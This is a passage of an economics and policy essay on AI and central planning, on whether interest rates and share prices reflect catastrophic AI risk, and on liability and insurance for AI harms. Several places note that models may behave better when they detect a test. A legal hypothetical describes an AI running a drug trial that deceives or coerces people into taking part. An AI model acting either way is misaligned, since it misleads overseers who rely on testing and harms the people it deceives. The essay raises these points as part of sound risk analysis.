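Headquarters must also be able to think about everything it owns. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at one half, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 15 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, about 3 if it can handle fifty, and about 1.5 if it can handle them all. AI raises K, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and search large databases for the rest. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for central control to be worthwhile.

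The evidence for the model is suggestive. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. However, most of that rise happened before modern AI, and large chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't estimate λ, on which the result depends.

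Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation. Models trained on common cases may fail on rare ones. Some decisions can't wait for a distant centre. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because a message takes at least three minutes to reach it. Laws may require a human to decide. If every firm uses AI, the machines will also create new situations for each other, so the economy may become harder to predict as fast as the centre's ability to predict it improves. This last point probably gives accelerationists their best way of holding both beliefs. AI can also spread knowledge outward from the centre. A café owner, for example, can get from a chatbot the legal and accounting advice that only a chain could once afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

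Even if they are right, the model doesn't show that Lange was right. Boettke distinguishes an organisation, which has an owner and a purpose, from an economy, in which millions of people pursue different ends. Walmart's headquarters can plan because it buys and sells at prices it doesn't set alone, and because it loses money when it misjudges its customers. A board that ran the whole economy would have no outside prices to check its plans against. The model is therefore a much stronger argument for bigger companies than for a planning ministry.

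### Knowledge that exchange creates

Boettke thinks that technosocialists, who hope to plan an economy with AI, repeat Lange's mistake of treating a problem of discovery as one of computation. One of his examples is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who predicted in 2016 that with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". Boettke draws on Hayek's 1968 account of competition as a process of discovery. Better machines might gather facts that are only scattered, but Boettke says that the knowledge competition produces "does not exist" outside that process.

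Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman. Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched it in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no record of their earlier wishes could have contained that demand.

But Morita did have some evidence. He had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. An AI with enough data might have detected this too and produced the same guess, but it would still have been a guess until somebody sold the product.

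Lange used almost the same fact to argue for planning. The television industry created the demand for television sets, he wrote, so today's prices are a bad guide to long-term investment, and a government has to decide on it as a matter of policy. Both sides agree that the information doesn't exist beforehand, but they disagree about who should decide what to invest in. Hayek's side has the stronger argument. If Morita had listened to his staff, another company could still have tried the idea, whereas nobody could have if a single planning board had turned it down. Markets keep this advantage however clever the board's AI is, as long as it sometimes guesses wrong. The board could let rival teams of AIs spend real money and compete for real customers, but that would recreate much of a market.

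The argument from tacit knowledge is less secure. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. It argues that a model trained on such meetings would miss a lot, because whoever chooses what to record may leave out the handshake and the pauses. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a similar claim about driving, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is physical, whereas the manager interprets what people mean. That may be true for now, but banks know which loans went bad, so they can test whether the manager or the model predicts defaults better. The Walkman is a stronger example because it doesn't depend on AI being unable to learn something.

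Experiments have so far done little to settle the dispute. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares ways of planning in a simulation, but it doesn't yet give them the same discovery problem to solve, a limitation noted in the paper.

Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of prediction, although he thinks regulators know a good deal. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he argues that no AI could have foreseen in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this more to missing data than to randomness, because such success depends on countless factors and on how people influence one another. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes one of his examples. In that study, 160 teams used machine learning and years of data to predict how families with unmarried parents would fare a year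 later, and their models did "only slightly better" than chance.

### What could a better-informed regulator know?

Most of these examples concern tastes, careers and new products. Safety rules often depend on other kinds of fact.

| Question | Does the answer depend on exchange and choice? | How far could AI help a central authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Will people want a tape player that can't record? | Yes, largely | It can improve the guess |
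| What should a café on this street serve? | Partly, and it changes | A good deal, if sales data reach it |
| What dose of a chemical is poisonous? | No | A great deal |
| Can an AI model help someone make a weapon? | No, though the danger also depends on who has access | A great deal, if tests are reliable |
| How will fraudsters use a model after its release? | Yes, largely | It can suggest possibilities and spot early cases |

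A chemical is poisonous whether or not anyone has ever traded it. Boettke himself distinguishes "kind" learning environments, such as chess, where the rules stay fixed and computers do well, from "wicked" ones, such as football, where players have to improvise as conditions change. A laboratory test of a chemical is much closer to chess. Cosmos Institute likewise accepts that a single system could in theory hold general scientific knowledge, and thinks that large language models arguably already do this very well.

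Testing AI models is less straightforward, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. But the resulting gap in knowledge is unrelated to prices, and selling the model would not necessarily close it.

Regulators also don't always need to predict particular events. Sunstein says AI can't predict the outcome of a coin flip, but anyone can predict that 1,000 flips will very probably give between 469 and 531 heads. He accepts that a powerful AI with rich enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities even in a complex system, though he expects some of these ranges will never narrow much. An agency writing a rule for thousands of cases can often work from the rate of harm, while a company launching one product needs to know whether that product will sell. But the rate of harm is much harder to estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

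AI could also do some of a regulator's reading. An inspector who read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 4,000 working years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), Free Systems hopes for such gains across government, from understanding data to hearing from citizens. But an inspector would have to trust the AI that does the reading, and it might come from the company under inspection.

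### From ignorance to power

The knowledge problem has protected people as well as limiting governments. As long as central direction wastes resources, a ruler or company that tries it loses wealth. If AI makes central direction efficient, that loss shrinks, and people have to rely more on laws and competition to protect them.

Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, doubts that AI could do everything markets do, but he would worry about central planning even if it could. He points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain as possible. A better computer might only have helped him find more grain to take. Hayek had a similar fear in 1944, when he wrote that modern technology made a planning authority far more dangerous.

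The centre may also be a company. Acemoglu notes that Google and Microsoft were already centralising information, and he imagines much of humanity getting its information from the same model. He thinks this has economic and political downsides, though he doesn't equate it with control by the Chinese Communist Party. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that large firms can lobby more effectively, and that firms whose AI selects and summarises the news gain influence over public debate. If AI reduces the reward for learning a skill, people may also study less and take less part in politics. The economist Roger Myerson, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that AI could concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen their local foundations.

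Acemoglu proposes turning Hayek "on its head" by using regulation to keep knowledge and power decentralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rules that could do this, including merger control and a right for customers to take their data to a rival. These can be general rules of the kind Hayek accepted, but enforcing them against very rich companies requires a strong government, which may misuse its strength.

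Accelerationists who argue from the danger of concentrated power, rather than from planners' ignorance, still have a good objection to an agency that runs AI research or decides case by case who may build a model. But the objection applies equally to a lab whose models direct a large part of the economy. In 2023, Verdon himself was already complaining about concentrated private control of AI.

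## Do market prices carry information about catastrophic AI risk?

Accelerationists trust markets to use knowledge that no regulator has, so their argument depends on prices responding to AI's dangers as well as its uses. Prices sometimes respond to facts that a government is trying to hide. When the public learned of American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, nobody had announced what the bombs contained, yet shares in lithium producers rose by 461 per cent while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research institute RAND, deduced from this that the bombs used lithium, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tell this story in their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

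Lithium shares could rise because some investors knew or suspected the secret, could profit by buying, and would live to enjoy the profit. A price carries information about a danger only if all three conditions hold. The first is already hard to meet for frontier AI, since nobody knows how some models behave when they don't detect that they are being tested. Even someone who knows that a model is dangerous may have no way to profit from knowing if the harm would fall on strangers, and if it would kill everyone, they wouldn't survive to use the profit.

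### Harm that buyers don't feel

In the example of the ten tin users, eight units are for sale and the price settles between 2 and 3. Suppose waste from the smelter gets into the wells of people who buy no tin, and each unit sold does them harm of 6. This doesn't make any buyer want tin less, so the same eight people buy it at the same price, as they would even if the harm were 60.

The three users who value tin at 5, 4 and 3 get a total benefit of 12 and cause harm of 18. If only the other five bought tin, the net gain would be 10 (a benefit of 40 minus harm of 30), leaving aside the cost of mining. When all eight buy, it falls to 4 (52 minus 48), but the price does not reflect this loss.

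The villagers know about their wells, but they can't easily trade on that knowledge. Suppose the harm of 6 is spread over 60 villagers, at 0.10 each. Together they would gain 3.50 by buying a unit at 2.50 and leaving it in the warehouse, but no single villager would pay 2.50 to save himself 0.10. Clean water here is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, so each villager would rather let the others pay.

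Harm to the buyers themselves does lower the price. If the tin is brittle and costs every buyer 2 in repairs, each is willing to pay 2 less, and the price falls to between 0 and 1. The seller loses 2 on every unit, so has a good reason to fix the problem.

Much of AI's everyday safety probably depends on this second mechanism. A hospital won't keep paying for a model that makes up doses, and a company won't let an agent near its payroll if the agent deletes files. Labs compete for these customers, and a reputation for reliability takes years to build. Demand for reliable models also gives labs a commercial reason to study how to make models follow instructions, which is a large part of safety research. But customers pay for a model that does what they want, so a more reliable model is also worth more to a fraudster.

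Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a global disaster, because they would benefit from it even if only others paid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for one's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety research. Its estimates are a poor guide to the right amount, because they vary greatly with how much people dislike risk. But this public goods problem is still a reason to expect too little spending.

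**Races between labs** can lead to too little safety even if investors fully understand the danger. Suppose two labs are each worth 10 if both spend a month testing their new models. A lab that skips the tests gets to market first and takes 5 from its rival, but the added risk of a disaster lowers the value of each lab by 3. If one lab skips, it is worth 12 and the other 2. If both skip, neither gains on the other and each bears the added risk twice, so each is worth 4. A lab is better off skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip and end up worth 4 instead of 10.

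Well-informed investors would lower both companies' share prices to 4. Those prices would be accurate, but they would not give either manager a reason to resume testing alone, because that lab's price would then fall to 2. A rule that made both labs test would raise both prices. The result depends on how much of the damage falls on the labs. If skipping the tests cost each lab 6 instead of 3, neither would skip them.

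### Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

A contract that pays 100 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its buyer, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. A bet only makes sense for a pessimist if it pays him in advance. For example, an optimist could give him 100 today, and he would pay back 200 in ten years if they are both still alive.

That is a loan at about 7 per cent a year. Anyone who borrows long-term is in effect making a small bet like this, because they won't have to repay if the world ends. If enough people expected extinction, they would borrow more and save less, and interest rates would rise.

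Chow and colleagues built their argument on this idea, and added that people would also save less if they expected AI to make them rich. They start from a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the economy's growth rate. The number σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it.

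Suppose σ is 1 and ρ is 1 per cent. If people expect growth of 2 per cent a year, the real rate should be 3 per cent. If they expect AI to bring growth of 30 per cent a year, the real rate should be 31 per cent, because people who will soon be much richer won't save unless the return is very high. The risk of extinction raises ρ, so a 5 per cent chance each year that everyone will die adds about 5 percentage points to the rate.

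Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, and Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 per cent in autumn 2021. For comparison, Chow and colleagues used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. After smoothing, the forecasts implied a 2 per cent chance of arrival each year until 2030, rising in steps to 4 per cent. Chow and colleagues assumed a 15 per cent chance that such AI would kill everyone and an 85 per cent chance that it would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year.

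Their model then gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent if nobody expected transformative AI. An even chance that it would arrive by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or investors were making an enormous mistake, and they thought the first explanation was reasonable.

In their essay, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent when they raised the chance that transformative AI would be deadly from 0 to 100 per cent. So even if their argument is right, we could infer from a high rate that investors expected a drastic change, but little about whether they expected plenty or extinction.

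Hayek thought prices were useful partly because people who use tin don't need to know why it has become scarce. Interest rates don't show their causes either, but for AI policy the cause matters. A government that expected AI to make everyone rich would be unlikely to want the same policy as one that expected it to kill everyone.

### Who would move the interest rate?

The evidence for the formula is better on growth than on extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates have tended to come before years of high growth, though the data start no earlier than 1985 and the observations overlap. The academic version of the essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds evidence from surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

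Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on extinction, so they looked at how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups had strong reasons to believe what they learned about their own lives. AI risk would affect interest rates in this way only if a great many savers took it as seriously as a diagnosis.

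A few well-informed investors could perhaps move prices by themselves, as they seem to have done with lithium. Chow and colleagues suggest two ways to profit if rates are too low. One is to bet that rates will rise, for example by selling borrowed long-term government bonds and buying them back after the price drops. They calculate that a rise of three percentage points would take about 60 per cent off the price of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

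But this bet pays off only if other people come to share the investor's expectations while there is still time to enjoy the winnings. An investor who thinks they will notice too late has no reason to make it. Chow and colleagues accept this objection, but point out that it applies only if AI takes over very suddenly and markets are slow to catch on.

The other way to profit is to borrow now and spend the money, which works even if catastrophe comes without warning. But one person can't borrow enough to move interest rates. A billion dollars is only about 0.006 per cent of the estimated $17 trillion of privately held US government debt. If betting on a correction looks pointless and individual borrowing barely affects rates, then rates mainly reflect what millions of ordinary savers believe, and the best-informed people have little influence on them.

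The formula also has exceptions. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. The academic version had already allowed for one such case. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, extra money stays valuable however rich they become, so they have no reason to save less, though their fear of extinction would still raise rates.

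### Bonds and new models

AI doesn't seem to be the reason real interest rates have risen since the pandemic, although the argument would predict a rise if investors were starting to expect transformative AI. Many estimates of the US natural rate, the real rate one would expect once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in the three days around each major AI release and found that their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They attribute about a fifth of the rise since 2020 to news about government deficits and call the rest a puzzle.

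Andrews and Farboodi (2025) had found the same pattern in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. Their latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds (the interest rates investors earn on them) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Once the researchers corrected for testing many bonds at once, the overall result was statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for a window of 30.

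According to the formula, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) is less likely. For the second explanation to account for the whole fall, each release would have to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or almost 3 points over 30 releases. It would be odd for investors to draw that conclusion from signs of faster AI progress, and Andrews and Farboodi also look for other explanations.

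The paper tests whether a change in extinction risk could be the sole cause of the rise in bond prices by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if investors had only become less afraid of it, both prices would have risen in the same proportion. At long maturities the ordinary bonds rose more, so something else also contributed, possibly a fall in expected inflation.

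Several economists have proposed explanations for how yields could fall even if AI is good for growth. Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and that they save much of the gain, which pushes yields down. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and lower yields by making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this second explanation, since the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved.

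In Caleb Maresca's models, AI can either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because wealth will decide who controls it, and this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent. In a 2026 paper, he shows that AI could lower rates if the gains go to people who own risky assets while people who buy safe bonds lose income.

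| What people come to expect | Likely effect on real interest rates |
|---|---|
| Very fast growth that most people share | Up |
| Extinction | Up |
| A disaster that most people survive | Down, because they save for it |
| More uncertainty about future incomes | Down |
| Growth that mainly benefits investors | Up or down, depending on the model |

Expecting a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could push interest rates in the opposite direction from expecting extinction, so someone who feared both might not change how much they save.

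The bond market may also respond to how labs release their models. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around open-weight ones. By the formula, yields would rise whether investors expected open models to bring more growth or more danger, so a safety regulator could not tell from the rise alone which they expected.

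Even the basic finding has been interpreted in opposite ways. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No", based on an earlier version of the study. The 2026 version concludes that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because a new chatbot would otherwise be unlikely to affect government bonds. The second interpretation seems better, but it shows only that investors think AI matters.

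### What a lab's shares leave out

Share prices seem a more natural place to look, and they respond to AI. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes how, in early 2026, software companies' shares fell to a third below their peak as investors worried that AI would ruin the companies' business. On 23 February IBM lost 13 per cent in a day. These losses fell on people who owned the shares and could sell them, so all three conditions held. They may not have been losses to society, though, since customers gain if AI makes software cheaper.

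A lab's share price reflects what its owners expect to earn. Suppose a lab is worth 100 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and do damage of 10,000 to other people. The risk lowers the shares' value by 1, while the expected damage to outsiders is 100. Unless someone makes the company bear more of that damage, investors have no financial reason to care about the other 99 per cent, even if they know about it.

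Shares can rise on news that AI has become deadlier. Suppose a new model will raise a company's profits by 20 per cent if humanity survives, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Shares that were worth 100 are now worth 90 per cent of 120, or 108, if nothing else changes. Selling them would not protect anyone, because cash would also be useless after extinction. Chow and colleagues make a similar point about Google's parent company Alphabet and the makers of AI chips, whose high share prices could reflect only hopes that AI will go well.

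The release of new AI models has no clear effect on share prices in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement around release dates in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chip company Nvidia.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people who fear an AI catastrophe should be able to profit from their belief, and that it is revealing that so few try. He repeated the challenge in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026). He advises spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if the stock market falls a long way, and keeping other savings invested as usual. He argues that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the options would pay out well before everyone died. If the worriers are wrong, they lose what they spent on the options, as they would with an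 insurance premium.

Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers thinks betting against the market would lose money if AI brings a boom and be pointless if it kills everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and for an investor that matters more than whether it then has a 5 or an 85 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

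Cowen had anticipated this reply, pointing out that shares tend to earn a normal return even for people who buy them for completely wrong reasons, so owning Nvidia proves little. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

The options would not reveal fears of sudden extinction, because no one could collect the payout. Suppose an option costs 1 and pays 30 if the market crashes. It is worth buying if the chance of a crash is above about 3 per cent. Anna thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster that crashes the market and leaves her time to collect, and a 5 per cent chance of sudden extinction. She should buy the option. Ben thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of that kind of crash and a 40 per cent chance of sudden extinction. He should not buy it, although he is much more afraid of AI than Anna is.

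Cowen's challenge works against people like Anna, who expect warning signs, but not against people like Ben. *You can't really bet on doom* also accepts that some bets make sense for people like Anna, such as betting against AI companies if the catastrophe will be gradual and harm the labs too. Anyone who predicts a visible disaster within a few years and has savings to protect should at least have considered such a bet. But even Anna has to worry that a severe enough collapse would leave whoever owes her money unable to pay.

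Cowen suspects that the worriers don't buy because, deep down, they think things won't turn out so badly. He may be right about some of them. If so, that is a reason to discount what they say about their fears, but it isn't evidence about what an AI model can do.

### Do calm markets mean AI is safe?

Some people have treated calm markets as evidence about AI itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes an appendix arguing that investors think transformative AI is unlikely, because otherwise they would have driven up interest rates. This is a fair rough guide to what savers believed at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about the future, and weaker still about the dangers of AI.

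Calm share prices are evidence of safety only to the extent that a real danger would have disturbed them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe for outsiders. He estimates that prices would stay calm 95 per cent of the time if the model were safe and 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, since hardly anyone could profit from knowing about the danger. If prices stay calm, he should lower his estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

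Now suppose the danger is that the model will corrupt its customers' accounts. Customers would complain and leave, and investors who found out early could profit by selling the lab's shares, so if the danger were real, prices might have only a 10 per cent chance of staying calm. Calm prices should then lower his estimate of the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

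## Can liability, insurance or private regulators put a price on AI risk?

When prices leave out the harm AI may do to strangers, a government can try to include it without directing anyone's research. It can make companies pay for the damage they cause, or require them to insure against it or hire a private inspector. These schemes are consistent with Hayek's view that officials cannot know which precautions suit each lab, because they leave that choice to people who know more and try to give them a reason to choose well. Marinho and Dickinson already rely on liability law, so accelerationists can support part of this approach without changing their view of regulators.

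### Paying for harm afterwards

In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a lab could spend $5 million on better monitoring to cut the chance of an accident costing outsiders $100 million from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The monitoring would be worth buying because it would prevent $8 million of expected harm. But if victims could never prove that a reasonable lab would have bought it, the lab would save $5 million by going without it.

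Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The lab now expects to lose $10 million without the monitoring and $2 million with it, so it buys the monitoring. A court only has to know who caused the harm and how large it was, and the lab uses its own knowledge to find the cheapest way of preventing it. This use of local knowledge is close to what Hayek admired in prices. But neither rule helps victims who can't trace the harm to a company.

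Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for a class of AI harms. In the magazine Noema, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, which already carry strict liability. His summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, points out that courts don't treat refraining from building a system as a precaution that reasonable care requires. Under a negligence rule, a lab that takes the usual care therefore doesn't pay for the harm its system still causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that in practice courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a few labs largely decide what the usual care is.

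Strict liability may also cost the public more than its supporters expect. Many people already have insurance that pays for their injuries, and Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that making companies insure against the same injuries would duplicate much of this cover and raise its total cost. This objection seems strong for everyday accidents but weak for catastrophes, which ordinary policies mostly exclude. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, though these are the harms a company is least likely to be able to pay for.

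### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets can gain $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, fifty times the gain. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to lose only 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It releases the model and makes a net $1 billion on average, even if courts enforce strict liability perfectly.

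The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the judgment-proof problem. Liability does not fully deter someone who can't pay for the harm he may cause. The problem also distorts smaller decisions. Better testing that halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.5 billion. The firm has no financial reason to reduce the cost of a disaster from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

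Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, doubts that this is the industry's main problem. He estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and a bill of that size would not bankrupt Microsoft or Alphabet. He also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if they had to keep that much cash in reserve. He thinks the race for market share and overconfident founders matter more. His argument is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but a $10 trillion one would bankrupt any of these companies.

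Nobody can sue after a disaster that kills everyone, so Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In an example from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. If releasing the system had also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of all human lives, spread across all such cases. With 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each, that comes to $80 billion.

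Each victim's share of the punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $80 billion. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss that the company could compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the danger by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm. Suppose the system deceived one patient, whose E_P is 1, and miscalculated the dose of another, whose E_P is 0.2, and both suffered equal losses. The average is 0.6, so the deceived patient gets five-sixths of the $80 billion and the other gets a sixth. These awards are meant to make the company pay, and would be absurd as compensation.

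For the firm with $100 billion, about $99 billion of the expected harm is harm it could never pay for, so a single near-miss case could take nearly everything it has. The firm already expects to lose $1 billion from the disaster itself. The threat of a near-miss case stops the release if it adds another $1 billion to that expected loss, which it does when the chance of such a case is above about 1 per cent. The remedy therefore works here as long as the firm thinks a near-miss is more likely than the catastrophe. But the firm still expects to pay far less than the harm it risks. With a 5 per cent chance of a near-miss, it expects to lose $6 billion in total, so it would go ahead with a release worth $10 billion.

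Weil concedes, in replies to readers, that his scheme would work badly if developers expect such warnings to be rare. He also accepts that a company might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. To discourage this, his formula gives the largest awards for the injuries most closely linked to the risk of catastrophe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises other objections. The damages would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, since American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Smaller accidents linked to the larger danger may be hard to find. Juries' estimates would vary widely, and a company might do better to hire good lawyers than to invest in safety.

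The worry about juries seems the most serious, because the jury has to supply the number that the market lacks, which is the chance of extinction. If it puts that chance at one in ten million instead of one in a million, the award falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. Weil would have experts test whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, but models may behave better when they detect a test. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty. They do, but his proposal still needs a public body to judge the risk, and that body would be a court ruling after an accident.

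### What an insurer has to know

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. This would give the insurer, a more cautious decision-maker, a say if a lab's managers underrate the risk or don't expect near-misses.

An insurer can turn what it knows about a customer into a price. Suppose its engineers visit two labs and conclude that one has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and the other a 0.5 per cent chance. To break even on claims, the insurer must charge them $1 million and $5 million a year. The riskier lab can save $4 million a year by becoming as safe as its rival. It can choose how to do that, and nobody in government needs to know what the engineers saw.

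American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants in the United States, works rather like this. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums to the results. Cyber insurance has a weaker record. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price instead of security, enforced their requirements unevenly, and arguably financed ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Allen (2026) recounts their findings in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Trout thinks the same insurers priced large attacks fairly well, since claims in 2017 came to only 32 per cent of premiums despite two worldwide attacks. Both views can be right, because an insurer can be profitable without making its customers safer.

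Most insurers don't yet know enough to price AI risk in this way, and many are withdrawing cover. A standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available to American insurers in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year and that state commissioners approved over 80 per cent of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Lucas reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) that the exclusions were still spreading in November and that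 most businesses had not checked their policies.

A few specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires customers to meet a safety standard and has outsiders test them every quarter. These specialists cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

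AI risk is hard to insure partly because many customers use the same model. Say an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 130. If they all run one model that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average payout is still $100 million a year, but an insurer with $1 billion in reserves would go bankrupt in the bad year.

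The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. According to Allen, they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyber attacks. They may well be right about chatbots that give bad advice. For catastrophes, however, Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war.

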